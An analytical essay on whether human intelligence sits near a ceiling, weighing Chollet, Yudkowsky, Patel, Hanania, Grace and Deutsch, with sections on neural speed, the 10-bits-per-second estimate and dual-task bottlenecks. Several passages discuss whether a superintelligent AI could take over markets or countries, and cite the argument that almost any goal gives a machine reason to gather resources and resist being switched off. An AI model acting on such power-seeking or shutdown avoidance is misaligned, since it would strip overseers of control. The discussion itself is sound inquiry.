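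Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks of our knowledge as a sparse set of facts and of reasoning as what fills the gaps between them. In Sosin's view, a better reasoner fills the gaps faster but produces no new facts. This is true, but it underrates what can be done with old facts. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but nobody had learned everything they could from the data before Einstein gave the first satisfactory explanation in 1915.

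Yudkowsky pointed out that the best human Go players were clearly not at the limit of what is possible in the game, and that anyone who expects the best humans to be at the limit elsewhere should explain where and why. This explanation was missing in 2017, but these more recent arguments supply it. Sosin answers that mathematics, coding and most administrative work suit machines because solutions are easy to check and small changes have orderly effects, while most of what matters belongs to complex systems that don't behave like that. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it concedes a lot, because a machine could stop at the human level on elections and still go far beyond it in mathematics.

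### The argument from very clever people

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, mostly argues that ability is seldom what holds people back. It disputes the idea that a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems would set off an intelligence explosion, because a mind solves problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Chollet argued that if the brain were the decisive part, the rare people with extremely high IQs would lead extraordinary lives, solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't do.

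Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”* (2018), a sympathetic summary from an outlet sceptical of machine intelligence, gives some of Chollet's figures. He thought people with IQs of 170 and above had mostly led rather banal lives, while the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126 and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Many mediocre scientists score in that range. On this account, IQ points above about 130 have little effect on what a person achieves.

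Scores above 160 are doubtful, but their rarity is a larger problem. On the normal curve, about one person in 21 has an IQ of at least 125 and about one in 655,000 has an IQ of at least 170, so some 31,000 times as many people reach the lower threshold. If each person above 170 were 1,000 times as likely to make a great discovery as each of the others above 125, only about one in 32 of the great discoverers in this group would have an IQ above 170. We should therefore expect a list of famous scientists with scores well below 170 even if ability mattered enormously. Studies that follow large groups of very able people can provide better evidence.

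Chollet made the point about circumstances more persuasively in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. He said that many people today may be as gifted as Einstein, but are like Einstein when he worked in a patent office. In his view, Einstein's achievement came from a genius meeting a big problem at the right time, and without the problem there is only potential. This is surely partly right, but Einstein was still at the patent office when he published special relativity in 1905, so he found his problem without a research post. His case supports the importance of timing more than the importance of a person's position.

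In December 2017 the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. He mentioned William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who lived in obscurity as an adult. But he thought that a large and fast enough simulated population of average humans would still speed up scientific discovery.

Chollet's other evidence comes from science as a whole. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described it as a superhuman problem-solving system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers. Yet he thinks its output grows only linearly while its use of resources grows exponentially. He cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries, and the ratings showed no acceleration over a century or more. Barak thinks scientific progress has been accelerating.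 Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent decades but blames human bureaucracies. If Chollet is right about the trend, adding more researchers of the usual kind produces smaller and smaller gains. Problems may also have become hard enough that a better kind of researcher would make more difference than before, but we can't tell from the trend whether they have.

Chollet thinks that civilization, rather than any single brain, solves the big problems. Yudkowsky answers with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Together, the thousands of brains were nowhere near thousands of times as capable as one, which Yudkowsky blames on the slowness of human speech. The game is evidence of how badly people can combine their thinking, but it is much weaker evidence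 about whether one mind could replace an economy, because chess requires no laboratories or supply chains.

### What von Neumann's life is evidence for

When Chollet asked why brilliant people hadn't solved supposedly unsolvable problems, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" John von Neumann, a mathematician, contributed to quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of the computer. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew most of the great scientists of the time, said none had a mind as quick as von Neumann's. Yudkowsky considers von Neumann the most impressive human on record and asks what we can infer from nobody having surpassed him.

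Call this fact *E*. It supports a near ceiling on ability only so far as it is more probable with a ceiling than without one. In Bayes' rule, the odds of a ceiling after we learn *E* are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × *P*(*E* | near ceiling) ÷ *P*(*E* | no near ceiling)

If there is a ceiling a little above von Neumann's level, *E* is very likely, say 0.95. Yudkowsky argues that *E* is also likely if there is no ceiling nearby. Einstein and von Neumann did not have brains 100 times the normal size or 10,000 times as fast, so we can't learn from their lives what such a brain could do. If the second probability is 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and someone who gave a near ceiling a 50 per cent chance should move to about 51.

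The figures are only illustrative, but there is a reason to set the second one high. On the normal curve, nearly 300 people are at least five standard deviations above average for every one who is at least six above. So even if cognition had no ceiling, the best human would probably be only slightly better than the next few.

The two probabilities would differ if ability did not follow the normal curve at the top, and nobody knows whether it does. If extreme values were more common than the curve predicts and there were no ceiling, someone far beyond von Neumann should have appeared by now, so the absence of such a person would be evidence for a ceiling. Yudkowsky's genetic argument, that no one is born with a complex mental organ that others lack, is a reason to doubt that human ability varies that widely.

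His comparison with chimpanzees suggests otherwise. If small changes in a brain can have vast effects, someone should occasionally make von Neumann look ordinary. A person who takes that seriously might put the probability of *E* without a ceiling at 0.5. The ratio would then be 1.9, enough to raise someone's probability of a ceiling from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent. So it is hard to hold both that tiny biological differences matter enormously and that von Neumann's life is no evidence about a ceiling.

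More detailed observations would separate the hypotheses better than *E* does. If von Neumann had been close to a ceiling, other outstanding people should have been just below it and hard to tell apart from him. Wigner's remark suggests that he was easy to tell apart from them, though reputation is a crude measure. The best test would be to observe minds much larger or faster than ours. If they turned out no more impressive than von Neumann, the case for a ceiling near the human level would be strong.

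The same reasoning applies to Chollet's claim about bottlenecks. He argued that a superhuman AI in a human body would do no better than a clever person, because otherwise the cleverest people would already control far more than they do. Yudkowsky asks why we should conclude that a machine can't take over the stock market because no human has. Von Neumann didn't take it over, but we'd expect that whether ability never brings that kind of control or such control takes far more ability than any human has had.

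### Whether intelligence brings power

More recent sceptics have mostly discussed how people become powerful rather than von Neumann. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, as it is commonly defined, then Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate more closely with height than with this kind of intelligence.

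Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, he argues, power comes from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Patel doubts that training AI systems to be good at coding and other economically valuable tasks will give them much power, though he doesn't deny that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives.

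His examples show less about the correlation than he suggests. Suppose power and abstract ability correlated at 0.5, which is high for psychology. People five standard deviations above average in power would then average only two and a half above the mean in ability, an IQ of about 138. The most powerful people would almost never be the cleverest, even though ability helped a great deal. One reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the essay, asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

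*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the definition of intelligence more carefully. It mostly agrees that charm and social skill are kinds of intelligence, because they also happen in the brain. But it distinguishes what makes one person powerful in a world of governments and markets from what made the human species powerful. A clever person on an empty plain has no voters or employees to win over. Yudkowsky's case rests mainly on the power of the species and Patel's on the power of individuals, which is partly why both can sound right.

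In his February 2023 essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania argued that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. Nobody needs to be brilliant to understand that five times five is 25. On a very hard problem, such as how America could bring democracy to China, he thought someone with an IQ of 120 would have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80, but he wasn't sure that 160 would be any better than 120. He thought we notice intelligence because we are obsessed with the narrow band of tasks that some people can do and others can't. He called himself a complete novice on AI and said he had low confidence in the argument.

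People are poor judges of which problems are too hard to solve. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. That person could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Anyone in 1517 who tried to separate easy problems from hopeless ones would have misjudged many of them.

Hanania has a better point about practice. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and each is a real game of chess. A program trying to take over a country could rehearse only on a model of the country, and it would have to test that model on the real country, which it does not yet control. He thinks a good model is nearly impossible anyway, because the interactions multiply so fast. Three people form three pairs, and six people form 15. The number of pairs among *n* people is *n*(*n* −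 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of *n*. That is far slower than the exponential growth he fears, though a country still has a great many pairs.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who discussed Hanania's essay by email with Hanania, objects to the idea of superintelligence on more basic grounds. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* quotes remarks from February 2023 in which he compares it to Superman's powers, which we can imagine but which may not be physically possible. Real intelligence, he says, is a set of algorithms for solving particular kinds of problems, and machines will probably always exceed people at some and not at others. This is close to a claim about limits, but it doesn't identify a limit for any particular problem. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker adds that the wish to dominate comes from the evolutionary history of one species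 of primate and is not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems. On this view, a very capable machine might have no interest in power. The usual reply, which Hanania takes from Bostrom, is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

Patel still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, through ordinary capitalist competition and without any single AI outthinking the world. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ predicts a person's income only modestly, but that a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does, because clever societies save and cooperate more. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while the country that had many people like him built an empire. The national IQ figures are disputed, and wealth may also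 raise test scores.

Machines might not need to think better than Trevithick to have that effect. Birth rates limit the number of clever people, but as Smith argues on Noahpinion, anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more copies of an AI. He thinks this alone could bring huge gains in productivity, even if human thought is already near a limit and each copy thinks no better than a person.

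## Two views on which human differences reveal no ceiling

Yudkowsky placed Einstein and the village idiot almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, and Chollet asked why the cleverest people don't run the world. Both were drawing conclusions about other minds from the differences between people. Katja Grace and the physicist David Deutsch give reasons to doubt that we can learn much this way. Grace thinks these differences may come largely from damage, while Deutsch attributes them mostly to what people have learnt.

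### Fast cars with broken parts

Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) replies to people who expect AI to pass quickly through the range of human intelligence because human brains are so alike. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that all look the same, though some can do several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building her own car, which is still slower than any of them. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the owner expects her car to reach rocket speeds soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But a rocket car that crawls because its fuel tank is broken already contains almost all the design work of a fast one. In Grace's example, the broken car is an afternoon of tinkering away from going fast, while the homemade car is two centuries away.

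A clever person may have a less damaged copy of the same brain rather than a better-designed one. Turning a dull brain into a bright one might then only require repair. Engineers whose machine performs like a dull person can't improve it that way, because they don't have the brain's design. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. Machines began outperforming dead people years ago, and nobody took that as a sign that they would soon outperform living people.

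Even if the analogy holds, a machine that improves whenever its builders make it larger might pass quickly through the human range of intelligence, though not because human brains are similar to one another.

### A spread that evolution would produce anyway

Grace also argues that we should expect people to differ in ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Eventually the two processes balance, and the population carries a steady number of these mutations.

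A simple model shows how this works. Suppose each child is born with an average of *U* new harmful mutations that affect the brain, and each one reduces its carrier's number of children by a small fraction *s*. If people carry *n* such mutations on average, selection removes about *sn* per person in each generation and mutation adds *U*. The average stops changing when the two are equal:

*n* = *U* ÷ *s*

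With *U* = 1 and *s* = 0.01, the average person carries 100 harmful mutations. The shuffling of genes gives some people more than others, and in the simplest version of the model the standard deviation is the square root of the average, or 10, so about two-thirds of people carry between 90 and 110. If each mutation lowers ability slightly, this variation alone will make some people brighter than others.

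These figures are only illustrative, but the calculation does not include how hard it is to design a better brain. People would differ by the same amount whether engineers could double human ability in a week or nobody could ever improve on it.

Grace accepts that the spread would be informative if the harm from a single mutation closely tracked the difficulty of designing the next small improvement. She also accepts that mutations may not be the main cause of the differences. How much we can infer from the spread depends on how likely it is that harmful mutations alone could produce a wide one, and she thinks we shouldn't rate this as very unlikely until we know more.

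She was arguing against the forecast of a fast climb, but her argument counts equally against inferring a ceiling just above the best humans. The fastest rocket car in the yard shows how well that design runs when little is wrong with it, but not what an aircraft could do. It may not even show what an undamaged rocket car could do. In the model above, a person with no harmful mutations would be ten standard deviations from the average, so nobody alive would come close.

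If harmful mutations were much rarer, some people would have almost none, and the most able people might be hard to tell apart. That would look like a ceiling, but it would be the limit of the human design and not necessarily of thinking. Grace's argument only removes a bad reason for confidence on either side, and isn't evidence that minds could be much more capable than ours.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

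Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, claims in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no machine could make up the difference, Deutsch thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

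The argument relies on a discovery by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to fixed rules. He showed that a single machine of this kind can do the work of all the others. It needs only a description of the other machine's rules on its tape, so that it can look up each rule and carry it out. This is why a laptop can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet without anyone rewiring it. Deutsch's case then runs roughly as follows:

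1. A universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform.
2. The brain is a universal computer.
3. So another mind's hardware can be better than ours only in speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory to their own thinking.
5. The ability to create explanations is universal too, so a mind that has it can go on to explain anything explicable.

He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that the first step is a claim about physics and could turn out to be wrong. If it is right, visitors from Alpha Centauri might have faster computers with more memory, but those computers could not do anything that is impossible for ours.

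Deutsch defends the middle steps in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel. He argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He extends this argument to special-purpose hardware. Suppose mathematical insight depends on a part of the brain that some people lack. That part can affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out the right signals and chemical changes could replace it.

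The fifth step is the least secure. A laptop is a universal computer but explains nothing, so explanation must also depend on the right software. Deutsch agrees, but he has no proof that any given program can explain either everything or nothing. In the book he says he is guessing that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. He notes that our abilities seem to have arrived in a single jump, and he says he knows of no good argument for levels in between.

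Without that step, his answer to Rees fails. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, and a theory could be beyond us in the same way. A contributor to the online discussion adds that we could not easily discover such a gap in our understanding, because we can't think of the ideas that are beyond us. At most, we could notice that we were confused.

### Why people differ, on Deutsch's account

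If all healthy brains have the same range, differences in ability must come mostly from software, by which Deutsch means the contents of a mind rather than the tissue it runs on. Patel challenged him with an American literacy survey in which more than a fifth of people scored at the lowest level, where they can't perform tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that defective hardware can't be the cause for so large a share of the population. He said these people could learn if they wanted to enough, as some of his relatives did when they had to migrate and learnt languages they had never wanted to speak. He even thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind, given intricate changes to its neurons.

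Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch answered that genes can supply software too, and that adoptive parents may unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. In *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), Patel concluded that the hypothesis is wrong because it can't explain why some animals are clever and some people are not.

Patel's objection is strong against Deutsch's account of human differences but weaker against universality itself, because two people could be able to learn the same things and still need very different amounts of time. But time then matters much more than Deutsch's claim suggests.

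### Possible, but not in a lifetime

A person with a pencil can carry out any program one step at a time. Bostrom's comparison of brains and chips used a processor with two billion cycles a second. If each cycle is one step, a person doing one step a second, day and night, would need 63 years to do what the processor does in one second. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) raises the related problem that a Turing machine has unlimited memory, while every brain and physical computer has a finite amount. niplav suggests that even a tulip could perform any computation if someone arranged for it to grow in the right directions and knock over the right things.

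Deutsch concedes much of this. He told Patel that he doesn't literally mean "any" program, because some would take too long. He mentioned the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)! ÷ 2 possible round trips, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. With 30 cities, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all.

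Good methods solve a 30-city problem quickly because they rule out most routes without checking them. So a difference in speed between two minds can be a difference in understanding. A mind that misses the shortcut will never finish a problem that another mind solves in seconds, though both could in principle carry out the same computation.

Deutsch can reply that people also find shortcuts, and can use any computer they build. This reply protects his claim but leaves it ruling out very little, since even a mind a million times faster than ours would differ from us only in speed. Deutsch and Bostrom could both be right, because Deutsch's argument is about what humans could do in principle, while Bostrom's quality superintelligence does things that humans cannot do in practice.

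### Ideas that have to meet in one head

Towell's notebook is a bigger problem for Deutsch's view, because paper gives a person more storage but doesn't increase the number of ideas they can combine at once. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram agrees with Deutsch that universal computation is easy to achieve, but says our small working memory is one reason we can't generally run programs in our heads. He expects that a bigger brain could work with more concepts and might see analogies between distant fields, such as relativity and biological evolution, that nobody now knows enough to see.

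A contributor to the online discussion compares Deutsch's person with a pencil to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces good answers in Chinese by following written rules. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese, but the person in the room does not. The contributor also suggests that a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic correctly without knowing what they were for. A child who forgot a rule could not work it out again.

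The best reply is that people can group things and treat each group as one idea, as they do when they think of lions and tigers as big cats. If a person can hold five ideas, each of which stands for five others, four layers of grouping cover 5⁴ = 625 items. Wolfram points out that people took most of intellectual history to arrive at the idea of universal computation, which is now quite easy to explain. Much of what looks like a limit of the brain may therefore be a lack of education, though he suspects that brain capacity matters as well.

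Grouping works well only if the groups capture what matters. Those 625 items form 195,000 pairs, but only 1,250 of those pairs, fewer than 1 per cent, are in the same group of five at the lowest level. A pattern that runs across the groups is easy to miss, and someone who doesn't yet know the pattern can't choose groups to suit it.

Deutsch's remaining answer is to change the brain. If new hardware worked closely enough with someone's neurons to become part of their thinking, the number of ideas they could combine might grow without limit. The contributor who raised the Chinese room accepts this, but adds that his enlarged self could not explain everything to his present self. If so, people face no permanent barrier, but a mind that understood everything might be as far above the present human mind as Yudkowsky supposes.

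### The facts in dispute

Grace and Deutsch disagree with the earlier views, and with each other, partly about matters of fact:

- **What limits the brain's speed?** Yudkowsky, Soares and Deutsch all assume that faster hardware could run the same thoughts sooner. That depends on what makes human thinking slow.
- **What would more speed buy?** The answer matters most for Deutsch, since speed and memory are the only advantages he thinks another mind could have.
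- **Why do people differ in ability?** Grace's evolutionary argument is strongest if harmful mutations cause much of the spread, while Deutsch thinks that defective hardware explains only the most severe cases.
- **Does achievement level off among the most able?** Chollet thought that IQ points above about 130 had little effect on what people achieve.
- **How much room is there above the best humans on each task?** Narayanan and Kapoor expect very little in forecasting elections, and Yudkowsky expects a great deal in science and engineering. If Grace or Deutsch is right, we can't settle this by comparing people with one another. We need to know how well the task could be done, or to see a machine do it better.

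## How fast the brain works and whether faster people are more intelligent

Nerve cells are slow by electronic standards, but deliberate thinking is much slower than nerve cells are, and researchers don't agree on the reason.

### Spikes, fibres and synapses

Neurons rarely get near the peak rate of 200 spikes a second in Bostrom's list. According to *The Language of the Brain* (2012), an axon, the fibre that takes a neuron's spikes to other cells, can carry several hundred spikes a second but more often carries just a few. The rate is low partly because spikes use a lot of energy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 35 times as much energy on communication between neurons as on computation.

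A neuron that fires five times a second on average can still fire within milliseconds of a strong input, just as a doorbell that rings five times a day sounds as soon as someone presses it. The length of a serial step therefore depends more on how long a signal takes to get from one neuron to the next than on a neuron's average firing rate.

A spike moves along a thin, bare axon at roughly 0.5 to 2 metres a second, about walking pace. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with regular gaps, and the spike in effect jumps from gap to gap. This raises its speed to about 6 metres a second for every micrometre (thousandth of a millimetre) of the fibre's thickness, so a fibre 20 micrometres thick reaches the 120 metres a second that Bostrom quotes. Fibres that thick serve the muscles. Most fibres inside the brain are closer to 1 micrometre thick, and at 6 metres a second a spike takes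 25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In a bare fibre it would take about 150 milliseconds to go that far, but only about a millisecond to travel between neurons a millimetre apart.

The spike then reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell. There it triggers the release of a chemical, which crosses a tiny gap and opens channels on the other side, all within about a millisecond. The next neuron's voltage must then rise to its firing threshold, which usually takes many inputs and several more milliseconds. So a step from one neuron to a nearby one takes roughly 5 to 10 milliseconds.

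### A hundred steps in half a second

Bostrom's estimate of about a hundred sequential steps in under a second is close to an older one, which the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard worked out from these delays in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). People can recognize a picture and respond to it in about half a second. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, the brain has time for

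500 ÷ 5 = 100

steps in sequence. Computer programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks. Like Bostrom, Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must work in parallel. They also thought that neurons had no time to send one another elaborate messages, so much of what a brain knows must lie in the pattern of its connections.

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot found an even tighter limit in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996). They flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each one contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after the flash, the brain's electrical activity already differed between photographs with animals and those without. At 10 milliseconds a step, the brain has time for about 15 steps before that difference appears.

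Both limits apply only to quick judgments. At 5 milliseconds a step, the brain could take 720,000 steps in an hour. A step in the brain is also not comparable to one processor instruction, because billions of neurons can act during it and each may combine thousands of inputs.

Deliberate thinking uses far fewer steps than this. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) put each step of a flexible, many-stage task at 100 to 500 milliseconds, or 20 to 100 times as long as Feldman and Ballard's step. An hour therefore allows only 7,200 to 36,000 steps. Slow fibres can explain at most a small part of the difference in step length. A perfect copy of a brain on faster hardware would speed up these long steps too, whatever causes them. But the cause matters a good deal for a mind of a different design, because it might not need the long steps at all.

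### Ten bits a second

Another way to measure the brain's speed is by how quickly a whole person can make choices. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate this rate at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and a choice among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. In the game Twenty Questions, for example, a guesser who usually wins is picking out one of about 2²⁰, or a million, possible things. The other player thought of that thing within a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

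Zheng and Meister's main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At two words a second and five characters a word, the typist makes ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly 5 bits. English is much more predictable than that. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text, and the results imply only about 1 bit per character. So the typist's rate is

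2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists slow down sharply when they type random letters, so they do depend on the predictability of ordinary text. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key and whether a stroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds, since neither affects the text.

One might blame the fingers, but people are about as slow when they only have to take something in. In 2023 the American speedcuber Tommy Cherry inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for other activities:

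| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognizing objects in a brief picture | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

Several of these are record performances. The New York Times (2024) reports that volunteers in a very large typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which is only about 4 bits a second by the same method.

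The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, the light-sensitive cell people use in daylight, can transmit about 270 bits a second. One eye has 6 million cones, so its capacity is about 1.6 billion bits a second. They round this to a billion, which is 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

Zheng and Meister measure information differently on the two sides of this ratio. For typing, they leave out everything predictable, but for the eye they count all that the cones could signal under ideal conditions, even though neighbouring cones usually receive much the same light. The retina removes some of that repetition, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million for the human eye, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. With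 that figure the ratio falls to a million, which still needs explaining.

### Speech, reading and movement

The figure of 39 bits a second for speech comes from a study of 17 languages, which found that faster-spoken languages packed less information into each syllable. That rate is about four times the typist's, but most of the difference seems to come from how much context the researchers considered. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to predict each word in recorded English conversations from more than half a minute of earlier talk. "Protein" is surprising by itself but not after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". Across almost 55,000 stretches of twelve words, they found about 4 bits a word and 13 bits a second. The true rate is lower if people predict one another better than the model does, and higher if they do worse.

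Reading and recognizing objects still come out well above 10 bits a second. The estimate for objects comes from an experiment in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most people named two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, that makes 20 bits in half a second. But the viewers may have kept processing the drawings after they vanished, which would lower the rate. Ten bits a second is best treated as a rough figure. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower figure, 3 to 4 bits a second, for the mental control that people use when they can't respond automatically.

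The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more basic objection. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two neuroscientists accept the limit for deliberate thinking but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", but told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

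Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses cube solving to show what information Zheng and Meister leave out. They count only the choice of move, which a skilled solver may make only a few times a second, but each turn also requires finger placement, grip, coordinated muscles and constant correction by touch. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that this count leaves out much of what a nervous system does, but their objection doesn't show that deliberate thought is any faster, and that is the kind of thinking that matters for science or strategy.

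### The thinking behind each choice

The bit rate also leaves out how much thinking goes into a choice. A chess player who picks one of 32 reasonable moves produces 5 bits. A beginner who moves after one second therefore produces 5 bits a second, which is 600 times the rate of a grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes.

Bergey and DeDeo make the same point about conversation. After "you did so badly on this exam that your grade is", the letter F is easy to predict and carries very little information. Many teachers would still pause before saying it, to make sure they were right.

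So 10 bits a second measures how fast people produce decisions, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the computation behind them. Dividing a computer's data rate by 10 does not give the factor by which a machine would outthink a person. Zheng and Meister go too far when they predict from the slowness of human behaviour that machines will excel at every human task. They base the prediction on the growth of computing power, so they need to support it with an argument about computation, and the bit rate doesn't provide one.

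### One decision at a time

Zheng and Meister's figure is more puzzling because people think about one thing at a time. They follow one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time. Meister told Scientific American that if people had 1,000 parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits a second, the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller.

Psychologists have measured this limit by giving people two easy tasks in quick succession. Someone hears a tone and says "high" or "low", and a moment later sees a letter and presses the matching key. If the letter comes soon after the tone, the key press is late, often by a few tenths of a second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The two tasks use different senses and different muscles, so the delay can't come from both tasks needing the same sense or the same muscles.

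In a 1994 review, *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, the psychologist Harold Pashler explained the delay by a central bottleneck. A person has to perceive a signal, choose a response and make a movement. The brain can perceive one signal while it deals with another, but it chooses only one response at a time. If *P*, *C* and *M* are the times for perceiving, choosing and moving, and the letter appears *t* after the tone, the response time to the letter is

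*RT*₂ = max(*P*₂, *P*₁ + *C*₁ − *t*) + *C*₂ + *M*₂

A person can't start choosing a response to the letter until they have seen it and finished choosing a response to the tone. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100. With a long gap between the tone and the letter, the response to the letter takes 400 milliseconds. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, it takes 550, because the choice about the letter is delayed by 150 milliseconds.

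This model predicts that if a faint letter takes 50 milliseconds longer to see, the response will slow to 450 milliseconds after a long gap but stay at 550 after a short one, because the extra time for seeing fits into the wait. A harder choice of key should slow the response by the full extra time the choice takes, whatever the gap. Pashler and James Johnston tested these predictions in 1989 and found essentially this pattern, which is strong evidence that the delay arises when people choose a response.

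It is less certain that people can choose only one response at a time. Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicœur showed in 2003 that many of the same results would appear if the two choices shared a limited capacity and each went more slowly. In experiments by Eric Schumacher and colleagues (2001), some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay after several practice sessions. The bottleneck may still have been there. If practice cuts the choice about the tone from 200 milliseconds to 50, the formula gives no delay at a 50-millisecond gap, because the first choice is over by the time the person has seen the letter. Brain scans by Paul Dux and colleagues (2009) support this explanation, since training shortened processing in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, instead of allowing the two tasks to be processed in parallel.

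### Why there is a bottleneck

A shortage of neurons is an unlikely reason. Zheng and Meister mention a realistic simulation of simple decision-making that needed only 2,000 neurons, and an image-recognition program with 650,000 artificial ones. A fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has about 5,000 times as many as a fly. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource, but Meister complained in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the literature is "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is.

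Zheng and Meister suggest an evolutionary explanation for why people follow only one train of thought at a time. The earliest nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can go only one way at a time. If thinking grew out of steering, it may have inherited this limit. *Human Consciousness* similarly argues that conscious events come one after another because behaviour does, and observes that a cat doesn't hunt and wash at the same time. These arguments explain why one train of thought was once enough, but they explain less well why humans never evolved more. A chess player who could examine a hundred lines at once would have a great advantage, even though the rules allow only one move per turn.

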